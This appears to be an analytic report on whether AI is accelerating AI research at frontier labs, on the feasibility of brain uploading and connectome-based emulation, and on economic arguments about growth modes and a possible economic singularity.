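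If AI makes researchers K times as productive, they have K times as many ideas to test, so a sensible company gives them K times as much research compute. Progress then also becomes K times as fast, since the exponents add up to 1. On a logarithmic scale, labor accounts for 55 percent of the gain and compute for 45 percent. Tadepalli applies this split to the 80 percent that METR credits to AI. With a total acceleration of 1.9, it works out as follows:

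| Cause | Share of the acceleration | Speeds up progress by |
|---|---|---|
| AI's help to researchers | 0.55 × 80% = 44% | 1.33 times |
| More research compute | 0.45 × 80% = 36% | 1.26 times |
| Other causes | 20% | 1.14 times |
| All together | 100% | 1.9 times |

In this version, AI makes researchers about 1.7 times as productive. If research compute had grown no faster than before, researchers would need to be 2.5 times as productive to get the same result.

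Tadepalli infers the growth in research compute from what Anthropic ought to have done rather than from data on what it did. His split also assumes that the price of compute stays the same however much Anthropic buys. If each doubling made further compute about 2.5 times as expensive, Anthropic would have bought less of it, and METR's 80 percent would be right. The company might also have bought more compute for reasons unrelated to AI's help with research. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year, which would pay for many more experiments even if AI had not helped researchers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they allocate their compute, which would let outsiders replace Tadepalli's assumption with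 data.

Even if his numbers are right, AI could in one sense have caused the full 80 percent. If Anthropic bought the extra compute only because AI had made its researchers more productive, neither gain would have happened without AI. But a runaway in software alone would have to happen on a fixed number of computers, so only the 44 percent would count toward it. His split is also more useful to governments considering limits on research compute.

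### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Ajeya Cotra draws a much more dramatic conclusion from the same assessment. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up researchers far more than that. She did not work on the assessment or see the redacted parts. Her argument has three steps:

1. Models improve through better algorithms and through more training compute. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to supply all the extra progress.
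2. Better algorithms require experiments as well as researchers. If the two are about equally important and research compute is unchanged, the researchers' speed-up has to be the square of the algorithms' speed-up.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so AI has to help more and more just to maintain the new pace.

The first step depends on s, the share of ordinary progress that comes from algorithms. If the overall pace becomes f times as fast, algorithms have to improve

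1 + (f − 1)/s

times as fast as before. The table shows what a doubling (f = 2) requires, leaving out Cotra's third step.

| Share of progress from algorithms | Algorithms' speed-up | Researchers' speed-up, research compute unchanged | Researchers' speed-up, research compute growing in step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 times | 9 times | 3 times |
| 67% | 2.5 times | 6.3 times | 2.5 times |
| 90% | 2.1 times | 4.5 times | 2.1 times |

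Cotra uses a range of four to nine times, which the third step raises to perhaps ten. She notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times with internal models, but given METR's trial, their reports are weak support for her estimate. The last column uses Tadepalli's assumption about compute, which gives a far smaller speed-up. Whether researchers are working twice or ten times as fast therefore depends mainly on how much research compute has grown, which is not public.

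*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) supports the lower rows of the table. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, less than outsiders had estimated. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This fits Tadepalli's argument, because a company can train fairly small models while spending heavily on experiments.

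Outside estimates of algorithmic progress are too uncertain to check Kaplan's claim. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that changing some statistical assumptions can alter an estimate nearly tenfold. It also suggests that most of what people call algorithmic progress may come from better training data. That would change the skills an AI researcher needs, because collecting and filtering data is different work from inventing algorithms.

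### Steady progress at Google

By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more compute and organizational investment.

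A month later the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) says the term covers AI helping scientists design, train and debug its successors. Faridi (2026), in *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*, cites the *Financial Times* as the source of the remark.

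Both statements can be true if the work is getting harder about as fast as AI's help grows, as Hanson said of chip design. Kavukcuoglu also linked AI's help to faster releases, but a company can release models more often by making each one a smaller improvement. The October report is better evidence than the interview on whether progress has sped up, because it rests on an index the company had tracked over time.

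Google's result makes it harder to believe that having AI write code is enough to double the pace of progress, since both Google and Anthropic already do this. Anthropic may have better AI researchers or use them more heavily. Its acceleration may also have had other causes, as nostalgebraist suspects.

### The stages of *AI 2027*

In April 2025 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an AI company automates its own research. *AI 2027* divides this process into stages and estimates how much faster algorithms improve at each stage than they would with human researchers alone.

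| Stage | What the AI can do | Date in the scenario | Algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | the best engineers' coding work, faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 | 5 times as fast |
| Superhuman AI researcher | the best researchers' whole job, including choosing what to try, also faster and cheaply | August 2027 | 25 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research at a level far above the best people | November 2027 | 250 times |

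AI has reached part of the first stage. Given a clear goal, it can make a piece of code run faster in far less time than people can. But the stage covers all the coding in AI research, and Anthropic's staff rate Claude's code as only about equal to their own. If the overall pace has doubled, then by the formula above, algorithmic progress is two to three times as fast as before, which is also short of five times.

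Nothing published so far shows that AI has reached the second stage. Anthropic says that people are still better at choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and recognizing a dead end. Kinniment and colleagues found that models also failed at a smaller part of the job, designing tests of AI that METR's staff would use. The critic Eryk Salvaggio objects to the term "self-improvement" because people still direct the "self" that is supposed to be improving. He is right about the AI systems of 2026. But AI can speed up the work enormously even while people direct it, and Anthropic argues that most progress comes from trying many small changes, which AI can already do.

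Mowshowitz considers METR's result several months ahead of the scenario, which has algorithms improving about 1.5 times as fast in early 2026 and three times as fast in January 2027. METR's figure of about two supports his view. If the right figure is 1.4, algorithms are improving only 1.4 to 1.8 times as fast as before, and the scenario is ahead of actual progress. Mowshowitz also quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend in Anthropic's internal data and projected that an AI would lead the company's research by mid-2027. That trend has only a short history, and extending it assumes progress on the tasks that have been hardest for AI.

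### A faster pace and a runaway

If Anthropic's progress stays at twice its old rate, ten years will bring twenty years' worth of improvement. That would still be exponential growth with a shorter doubling time, rather than a runaway, in which the pace itself keeps rising. With a fixed number of computers, a runaway requires the return to research, r, to exceed 1.

Cotra's headline claim, that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, assumes that the acceleration compounds. METR's data cover only about a year since the pace changed, which is too short to tell a single increase from the start of a series. Her third step suggests that if AI's help stopped growing, the pace should gradually fall back as improvements got harder to find. So if Anthropic kept up the doubled pace through 2027 with no extra growth in compute or staff, AI's help would probably still be growing.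 A second large increase under the same conditions would be much stronger evidence of a runaway. Nostalgebraist's explanation could not account for it, since a company can adopt reasoning training only once.

The tests may not be good enough to detect a speedup. Anthropic's models already get nearly full marks on many of the benchmarks in its index, so those benchmarks cannot show whether the models are improving faster.

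## Uploading: copying minds into computers

If AI pulls far ahead of people, one way to keep up would be to move human minds into computers. In *After Life*, an article adapted from his book *Mind Children*, Moravec (1989) complained that a long life loses much of its point if people spend it listening to machines explain their discoveries in baby talk. He thought better genes would not be enough, because neurons switch less than a thousand times a second, while computer parts switch billions of times.

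His solution was uploading. A brain implant adds a machine to a living brain, but an upload no longer needs the brain at all.

### Moravec's surgeon

In Moravec's procedure, the patient lies awake beside a computer fast enough to run a human mind:

1. A robot surgeon opens the skull and places a hand full of microscopic instruments on the brain.
2. The hand scans the top few millimeters, recording the structure of the tissue and the signals passing through it.
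3. The surgeon writes a program that models this layer and adjusts it until its signals match those of the real tissue.
4. The patient presses a button that makes electrodes override the tissue with the program's output. Pressing and releasing it should feel no different.
5. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the layer of tissue and moves on to the next.
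6. When the skull is empty, the surgeon lifts out the hand and the body dies. The program then wakes up in a robot body.

The uploaded person could think a thousand times faster, keep backup copies and travel between planets as a signal. Two or more copies could also run at once, which challenges the idea that the upload is the original person.

Moravec's surgeon scans by magnetic resonance, which hospitals use on living brains. According to *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), the movement of water in living tissue limits the resolution of such scans to about 7.7 micrometers. Sandberg and Bostrom expect a working copy to require a resolution of about 5 nanometers, some 1,500 times finer. The surgeon's hand would also have to do the work of the missing tissue while the patient went on thinking. They conclude that gradual replacement is unlikely to come first, because anyone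 with the technology for it could more easily take a brain apart and scan the pieces.

In the scan-and-copy method, technicians preserve a brain, slice it, photograph every slice and build a program from the images. Because the slicing destroys the brain, no one can test the copy while the original still exists.

### The 2008 roadmap

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom wrote their roadmap at Oxford after a workshop with specialists in brain scanning, neuroscience and computing. They divide the work into three steps:

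1. Scanning: technicians fix the brain with chemicals so that it does not decay, cut it up and image it, probably with electron microscopes.
2. Translation: software traces each neuron through the images and finds its synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to each other. It then estimates from their appearance how each cell and synapse behaves.
3. Simulation: a computer updates the state of every part from moment to moment and exchanges signals with a simulated body and surroundings.

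This plan is attractive because it does not require anyone to understand how the brain thinks. A programmer can run an old video game on a new computer by imitating the old chip, without knowing anything about the game. In the same way, a brain emulation needs only a list of the brain's parts and the rules for how each part responds to the others.

Uploading assumes that below some level, finer details stop mattering. This is true of a computer's logic, where small changes in voltage don't alter a 1 or a 0. In turbulent fluids, the fine details keep mattering, and if the brain resembles them, emulation may be impossible. Brains are noisy, so the copy only has to stay within the range of what the original person might have done.

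Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail, from whole mental functions down to quantum states. The table shows the levels with full estimates for a human brain, apart from level 8. The last column gives the year when they expected a million dollars to buy enough computing power, first assuming hardware improves quickly and then assuming it improves slowly.

| Level | Smallest things in the model | Storage (terabytes) | Operations per second | Year |
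|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | groups of neurons | 50 | 10¹⁵ | 2008 or 2023 |
| 4 | single neurons that fire | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ | 2019 or 2042 |
| 5 | electrical state of each part of a neuron | 10,000 | 10²² | 2033 or 2068 |
| 6 | concentrations of small molecules | 10⁶ | 10²⁵ | 2044 or 2087 |
| 7 | concentrations of proteins | 10⁷ | 10²⁶ | 2048 or 2093 |
| 9 | where clusters of proteins sit in the cell | 10⁹ | 10³⁰ | 2063 or 2119 |
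| 10 | single molecules | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ | 2111 or 2201 |

The computing required rises so steeply because finer models contain more things and update them more often. Level 6 has 10¹⁸ quantities, each taking about 1,000 operations to update, 10,000 times a second, for a total of 10²⁵ operations a second. Level 10 has 10²⁵ molecules and 10¹⁵ updates a second. Most of the workshop's participants expected levels 4 to 6 to be enough.

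Hardware has progressed at a rate between the two trends. In early 2025 a million dollars bought about 500 of the Nvidia cards that matched Moravec's estimate for the brain, which together perform about 5 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, a twentieth of what level 4 needs. A copy running at a twentieth of normal speed would take nearly three weeks to live through a day, but it would still be a copy of the mind. Missing data are a more serious problem because they would make the copy inaccurate.

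### From the worm to the mouse

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. In 1986, researchers in Cambridge, England, published the first one, which covers the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*. The project took 15 years, and the researchers traced the neurons by hand on printed photographs. Nobody has fully emulated the worm in the 40 years since the map was published.

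*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) describes the main attempts. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, produced a simulated worm that crawls, but for a long time its body sent no signals back to its nervous system. In 2024 a model called BAAIWorm added those signals, and its worm zigzags toward a target as real ones do. The model includes only 136 of the worm's neurons, and its builders adjusted the strengths of the connections until the model's activity resembled recordings from living worms, rather than measuring them.

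Mapping has advanced much faster than modeling. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a connectome of a female fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons. It left out the nerve cord, roughly the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Finch's *Scientists mapped a fruit fly's 160,000 neurons* describes a June 2026 map that includes both. MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* announced another in September, with 166,700 neurons. To make it, researchers cut the tissue into 66 pieces, then repeatedly scanned the surface of each piece and shaved off a thin layer. Seven electron microscopes ran for a year, according to UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*.

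In mammals, researchers have mapped only fragments of the brain. The largest mapped piece of mouse brain, published in 2025, is a cubic millimeter of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. That is about 0.2 percent of the brain, and people have checked only a small fraction of the mapped neurons for tracing errors.

### What a wiring map leaves out

A connectome shows which neurons touch, but it mostly lacks three things that a working copy needs:

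- Strength: how much a signal from one neuron changes the next.
- Chemistry: which molecules each cell releases and responds to. Some drift through the tissue and affect neurons that have no direct connection to the cell.
- Learning rules: how connections change with experience. Without them, a copy could not form new lasting memories.

In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues switched on the worm's neurons one at a time with light and measured how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from what researchers would predict from the wiring map, partly because of those drifting molecules. An average map is also not enough to copy an individual worm, since up to half of the synapses can differ between two worms of the same age and sex.

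The best-known fly model, which Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024, fills the gaps with very simple assumptions. Every neuron follows a standard equation:

τ dV/dt = −V + I

Here V is the neuron's voltage above its resting level, I is the input from other neurons, and τ sets how quickly the voltage leaks away. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and V resets. This raises or lowers the voltage of each neuron it connects to, in proportion to the number of synapses between them. The model correctly predicted much of what neurons do when a fly feeds or grooms, so the wiring alone carries a lot of information about instinctive behavior.

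In March 2026 a San Francisco company, Eon Systems, connected this model to a simulated fly body. Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, claimed 91 percent "behavior accuracy". *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* replied that Eon had only combined existing models and that its fly had no nerve cord. The missing nerve cord is a serious gap because, as Finch reports, a fly's legs do not need a signal from the brain before each step. Something other than the copied brain must therefore have produced most of the simulated walking.

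Two weeks later, another team used a network based on the worm's connectome to control a simulated fly body. The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* presents this as a warning about using deep learning to model biology. If a network based on a worm's connectome can make a simulated fly walk, then walking is very weak evidence that anyone has copied a fly's brain.

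Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which gives the same outputs as the original, from an emulation, which produces them through the same internal causes. A language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation. If asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, it would probably invent something plausible. Stanford's planned "digital twin" of the human brain may also be a simulation, since the scientists intend to train a model on five years of data. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts that the plan is feasible or useful.

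Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, responded to Eon by calling for agreed standards of success. The 2008 roadmap already contains a good one, which is to train an animal before scanning it and then check whether the copy remembers the training. A copy that reproduced only the instincts every fly has would fail this test.

### What a mouse would cost

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many as the fly brain mapped in 2024. A mouse brain has about 70 million. The male fly's map took 44 person-years of labor. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping cost $16,500 per neuron in today's money for the original worm map, and about $100 per neuron in recent work on zebrafish larvae. The table scales the male fly's labor and the zebrafish cost up to larger brains.

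| | Male fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 166,700 | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Labor (person-years) | 44 | 18,000 | 23 million |
| Cost at $100 per neuron | $17 million | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| Raw images (terabytes) | – | 1 million | 2 to 2.8 billion |

These estimates are rough, because mammals' larger and more tangled neurons raise the cost of mapping, while AI that now traces neurons with far fewer errors reduces it. A mouse map would still probably cost billions of dollars, comparable to the cost of a large particle accelerator, and a human map is unaffordable at present prices.

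Running a simulated mouse brain would be the easy part. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that one modern AI chip is fast enough to run a simple model of all its neurons, though the model would need the memory of about four to seven chips.

Eon wants to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer*. That schedule is not realistic, because in that time someone would have to map 500 times as much tissue as the largest mouse brain map so far covers, and also work out what the map leaves out.

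### Whether preserved structure holds memories

Scan-and-copy works only if a dead brain still contains the person's memories, which it wouldn't if they depended on continuous electrical activity. *Structural brain preservation* points out that surgeons sometimes cool patients until this activity stops, and that the patients wake with their long-term memories largely intact. Worms also kept a learned behavior after researchers cryopreserved and revived them, though *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* cautions that nobody has independently repeated the experiment.

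This suggests that memories are stored in the brain's structure, but doesn't show which part of that structure stores them. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports a 2024 survey of 312 neuroscientists. About 70 percent agreed that long-term memory consists mainly of connections and their strengths, not of finer molecular details. But the respondents reached no consensus on which features someone would have to measure to read a memory.

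The median respondent gave a 41 percent chance that an ideally preserved brain would keep enough information to decode at least some memories, though answers clustered around 10 percent and 75 percent. The median chance that someone could in theory build a full emulation from such a brain was 40 percent, or 62 percent with recordings made while the animal was alive. A full emulation should be clearly less likely than decoding a few memories, because it needs far more information. The nearly equal estimates of 41 and 40 percent suggest that many respondents were guessing.

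The survey also asked when the first emulation of each animal would exist:

| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

Fewer than one in ten of those invited took part, and people interested in the subject may have been more likely to respond. The respondents also gave these dates before the AI results of 2026, which might have changed their minds about how fast research can go.

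### Would the copy be conscious?

A copy might remember, talk and joke exactly like the original and still have no experiences. Functionalists think this is impossible because they define a mental state by its causes and effects, not by what it is made of. A perfect emulation would have the same pattern of causes and effects, so in their view it would feel pain as the original did.

Searle defended the biological view that consciousness comes from the particular chemistry of brains, as digestion comes from stomachs, and a simulated stomach does not digest anything. Functionalists can reply that a simulated calculator really does add. Neither comparison settles whether consciousness is more like digestion or addition.

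*Biostasis* describes an intermediate position, that a copy needs the same physical interactions between its parts as the brain. On this view, an ordinary computer program might fail, but a chip with a separate physical circuit for each neuron might succeed.

Chalmers's argument from gradual replacement is the best known on the functionalist side. Suppose a surgeon swaps a person's neurons one at a time for chips that do exactly the same job, so the person's behavior never changes. If the person has no experiences once every neuron is replaced, then those experiences either vanished at a single neuron or faded slowly. It is hard to believe that one neuron could make all the difference. But if experience faded, then halfway through the person would be thinking clearly and yet wrongly insist that colors looked as bright as ever while barely seeing them. Chalmers finds that implausible too,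 so he concludes that experience would remain.

Searle accepted the possibility that Chalmers rejects. He imagined patients who feel their awareness shrink while their mouths report that everything is fine. Pressing Moravec's button can't show who is right, because if the program does exactly what the tissue did, the patient will say "no difference" whether or not there is one. Chalmers's argument makes Searle's outcome seem strange, which is a reason to doubt it but doesn't rule it out.

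Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026) quotes Andregg as saying that nobody knows what Eon's fly experiences, but the company takes seriously the possibility that it experiences something. This uncertainty would be much more serious for copies of mice and people, and early copies would probably be faulty.

### Would it be you?

Even a conscious copy might be someone else. Suppose a scanner leaves the original person unharmed and the copy wakes up across the room. The two can disagree with each other, so they are two people, and the copy's survival would not console the original about dying. Destroying the original during the scan does not seem to make the copy the same person. Making two copies adds a further problem, because if each were the same person as the original, they would also have to be the same person as each other.

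The British philosopher Derek Parfit accepted much of this in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) but denied that it matters. He imagined a machine that destroys a traveler on Earth and builds an exact replica on Mars. In his view, people should care whether someone in the future continues their memories, plans and character, not whether that person is strictly identical to them. If he is right, uploading is about as good as ordinary survival, a conclusion many people cannot accept.

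Susan Schneider, an American philosopher, argues in *Artificial You* (2019) that a mind is not a program. A program is abstract, like an equation, and can run in many places at once, whereas a person is a particular thing that follows a continuous path through space and time. Sending a person's information to a computer breaks that path. She also objects to merging with AI by replacing the brain piece by piece, since at some point the person might cease to exist without anyone noticing.

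Gradual replacement answers part of her objection, because the person never stops thinking and a finished copy never exists alongside a living original. Chalmers thinks that if replacing 1 percent of a brain preserves the person, a hundred such steps probably do too. He regards gradual replacement as the safest way to upload.

But small steps can add up to a large change. Sandberg and Bostrom mention a thought experiment of Parfit's in which tiny replacements slowly turn one person into another. The parallel is imperfect, because Moravec's patient keeps the same memories and character at every step. A stronger reason for doubt is that the finished program could be identical, bit for bit, to one made by scan-and-copy. If the first is the patient and the second is not, that can only be because of their different histories.

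People do care about history in other cases, since they value an original painting above a perfect forgery. But it is hard to say how slow the replacement has to be to preserve the person. If ten hours is slow enough, one second might be too, and replacing everything in one second is almost the same as scan-and-copy. The surgeon could also keep the removed tissue alive and reassemble it, and the original brain would wake up with its own claim to be the patient.

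### Before human-level AI, or after

Hanson expected uploads to come first. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a world that runs on brain emulations, or "ems". Employers copy the few hundred most productive people many times, and competition pushes wages down to the cost of running an em. A typical em thinks about a thousand times faster than a human, and many exist only for a few hours to do one task. Ordinary people who have investments live off them.

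He had two reasons for this order. Emulation does not require anyone to understand intelligence, and progress on other kinds of AI seemed very slow. When he asked experienced AI researchers how far their own fields had come in twenty years, most said 5 to 10 percent of the way to human ability. At that rate, the rest would take centuries, while he thought emulation might take about a century.

Hanson's forecast that uploads would arrive before AI matched people looks unlikely. AI now proves theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, while researchers are still trying to emulate the worm. Hanson was right that engineers could produce intelligence without understanding it, but they did it by training networks on text, which is far cheaper to collect than brain scans. AI still falls short of people at some kinds of work, so his forecast is not strictly refuted, but uploads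 would need an extraordinary advance to arrive first. Sandberg and Bostrom had listed AI among the technologies that might overtake emulation.

Uploading could still come later, with AI's help. Between the worm and zebrafish maps, the cost of mapping a neuron fell by a factor of 165 in about forty years, halving roughly every five years. Mapping a human brain for $1 billion would require a price of about one cent per neuron, or another 13 halvings. At the old pace, the price would reach that level in about 2095. If AI made the price halve every year, it would get there in the late 2030s.

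AI is well suited to tracing neurons, and perhaps to inferring how a cell behaves from its appearance. The second task resembles predicting a protein's shape, which AlphaFold learned from well over a hundred thousand known examples. But neuroscientists have almost no brains with both a full map and recordings of activity. The recordings would have to come from living animals, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to prevent complete recordings of mammal brains for the foreseeable future. They propose learning the rules that link a cell's appearance to its behavior in worms, fish and flies, then applying them to larger brains.

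People who die before then could have their brains preserved for later uploading. But the survey's 40 percent figure applies to brains preserved under ideal laboratory conditions. In practice, the brain usually goes without blood for some time before preservation, and its cells and synapses begin to break down.

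## Economic growth and the claims of 2026 that the singularity has begun

Hanson expected an economy of uploads to double every month or so. He had reached a similar figure in 1998 from economic history alone, so one argument for the sixth stage, in which output grows far faster than it ever has, does not depend on uploads.

### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output over two million years. Hardly anybody measured output before the last century or two, so the economist Brad De Long had estimated it from population, reasoning that most people in the past consumed about the same small amount. Hanson found that this history looks like a few long periods of exponential growth, which he called growth modes, each far faster than the one before.

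He tried two versions. One adds the exponentials together. The other, which he prefers, also allows a new mode to replace an old one suddenly or to build on it gradually. The table gives the time output takes to double in each mode.

| Mode | Simple sum | Preferred version |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed | 58 years | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |
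| Next mode, if the pattern holds | 3 weeks to 4 years | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |

In the preferred version, the economy grew about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. Another jump of that size would make the economy double about every two weeks. Three months earlier, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998) had put the next doubling time between one month and four years.

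Two transitions are very few to generalize from. Hanson gets a third by comparing the spread of early humans with the growth of animal brains over 550 million years, but brain size is not a measure of output. The 58-year mode may also be only the slow middle of the change from farming to industry. Counting it as a separate mode instead raises the upper estimate from about two weeks to four years.

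Hanson checked his method by fitting both versions to data that stopped in 1900. The simple sum forecast that output would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold, while his preferred version forecast only a 22-fold increase. The first forecast is impressive, although he already knew how the century had turned out when he chose the form of the model.

The years since then are a fairer test, and both versions predict faster growth than occurred. In the preferred version, industry overtakes farming in 2020, when the growth rate is the average of the two modes' rates. That average is 5.7 percent a year, a doubling every 12.5 years. The simple sum implies nearly 5 percent. The world economy has grown by about 3 percent a year since 2000.

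More recent work questions whether growth within a mode is exponential. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) found that productivity tends to rise by a constant amount rather than a constant percentage. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, it grows 2 percent in the first year but only 1 percent a year once it reaches 200. The yearly gains became larger only around 1650, 1830 and 1930. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) reports that professional forecasts also fit this pattern. Additive growth counts against Kurzweil's smooth acceleration but leaves room for rare jumps like Hanson's.

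In a later abstract, Hanson wrote that the pattern only "weakly suggests" a new growth mode within a century. Growth has sped up enormously in the past, but that is poor evidence of when it will do so again or by how much.

### Nordhaus's six tests

The Yale economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that a singularity was approaching. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, defines it as economic growth above 20 percent a year. His model has two inputs, labor and "information capital", such as computers and software:

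growth of output = α × (growth of capital + improvement in capital) + (1 − α) × growth of labor

Here α is capital's share of income. It changes depending on σ, which measures how easily one input replaces another. If σ is above 1, businesses shift toward capital as it improves, and α rises toward 1. Capital then produces nearly all output, including more capital, so growth accelerates without limit even if computers improve at a steady rate. If σ is below 1, α falls toward zero, and better computers eventually make almost no difference to growth.

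In one simulation, Nordhaus kept labor constant, let capital improve by 10 percent a year and set σ at 1.25. After about 70 years, growth exceeded the range of his chart. Wages were also rising by 200 percent a year in year 80, although workers by then received a tiny share of income.

He derived six tests from this model and applied them to American data. Two were weakly positive, one was ambiguous and three were negative. The table adds recent figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) and, for computers, from Rainey's *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (2026).

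| Sign of a singularity | Nordhaus's result | Recent figure |
|---|---|---|
| σ between capital and labor is above 1 | ambiguous: about 1 | – |
| Productivity growth is rising | negative: it peaked in the 1950s | 2.3% a year since late 2019; 2.2% since 1947 |
| Capital's share of income is rising | positive: up about 0.5 points a year since 2000 | 47.3%, the highest since at least 1947 |
| Capital is growing faster than output | negative: the ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 | – |
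| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | positive, but over 100 years from dominating | investment in computers up at a 37.4% annual rate |
| Productivity is rising fast outside information technology | negative | 0.3% a year in manufacturing since late 2019 |

Nordhaus used total factor productivity, which accounts for capital as well as labor, whereas the recent 2.3 percent is growth in output per hour worked. The recent figures are therefore not an exact substitute for his. The 2.3 percent rate is well above the 1.5 percent of 2007 to 2019, but it only returns growth to its postwar average, and it is below the nearly 3 percent a year of the Internet boom from 1995 to 2004.

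Capital's share of business output gives the strongest positive result, since workers' share is now the lowest in the series. Nordhaus expected runaway growth to become obvious once capital's share passed 80 percent, which he projected for about 2100. The share is now 47.3 percent, and at the same increase of 0.47 points a year it would reach 80 percent in about 2096. It has therefore followed his trend, with no sign yet of rising faster.

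If Nordhaus's model is right, these dates are probably too late, because they come from a straight line and the process is supposed to accelerate itself. The tests are more useful for judging whether an economic singularity has already begun. They showed that it had not when he ran them, and the updated figures show little change.

### Why better software may leave growth slow

If σ is below 1, spending shifts from the kinds of work that become very cheap to the kinds that do not, an effect the economist William Baumol described in the 1960s. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this to AI in "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth", arguing that growth may depend less on what people do well than on what is essential and hard to improve.

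Suppose software tasks start as 10 percent of costs and double in output every year, while everything else grows by 1 percent a year. With σ at one half, total output is

Y = 1 / (0.1/A + 0.9/B)

where A is the output of software tasks and B that of all other tasks, both starting at 1.

| Year | Software tasks | Everything else | Total output | Growth that year | Software's share of costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
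| 1 | 2 | 1.01 | 1.06 | 6.3% | 5.3% |
| 2 | 4 | 1.02 | 1.10 | 3.7% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 32 | 1.05 | 1.16 | 1.4% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1.10 | 1.23 | 1.0% | 0.01% |

A thousandfold improvement in software raises total output by 23 percent, and nearly half of that increase would have happened anyway. Growth surges at first, but then tasks that improve slowly make up almost the whole economy.

In practice this effect has been weak. Nordhaus examined 89 categories of American consumer spending since 1929 and found that the categories whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending. He estimates that this slowed the growth of total consumption by only about 0.1 percent a year.

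The conclusion also depends on the slow tasks staying slow. Aghion, Jones and Jones show that growth can stay steady if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, but can keep accelerating if they take over all of them. Nordhaus uses the example of an aircraft to show why the last few tasks matter most. Going from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, while going from one to none removes the limit on output per pilot.

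The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo point out that innovation keeps creating new tasks for people. Nordhaus replies that superintelligent machines would automate new tasks faster than they appeared. That seems right, but he assumes the superintelligence that the economic data are supposed to help detect.

### Robots that build robots

Most of the slow tasks are physical. If robots could do them, they could also build more robots and factories, and the number of workers would no longer depend on the number of people.

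Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought estimated in "The Industrial Explosion" (2025) how fast AI and robots could expand physical production. AI would first direct human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers. They think robots and their factories could double about once a year with existing physical technology. Eventually, molecular machines might copy themselves in days or weeks, as some living things do.

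If a sector starts at a thousandth of the size of the economy and doubles every year, it matches the rest in a little over ten years. Hanson pictures a new growth mode starting in a similar way, with a small part of the economy growing at the new speed long before anyone sees an effect on the total. He adds that most fast-growing sectors slow down as they run into the limits of the economy around them, and very few change the whole economy.

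The yearly doubling has to include everything the robots need. Robots that assemble other robots still require mines, steelworks, power stations and chip factories, and a modern chip factory takes years to build. AI could perhaps speed up construction a great deal, but the doubling can be no faster than the slowest essential item allows. The estimate also assumes robots that can do all this work, and AI is still far worse at physical tasks than at software.

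Nordhaus is less worried about physical limits, because the energy needed for one computation has fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since the 1940s. However, engineers achieved that by making the parts smaller, and they can't shrink a house or a tractor in the same way because it has to be a certain size to be useful.

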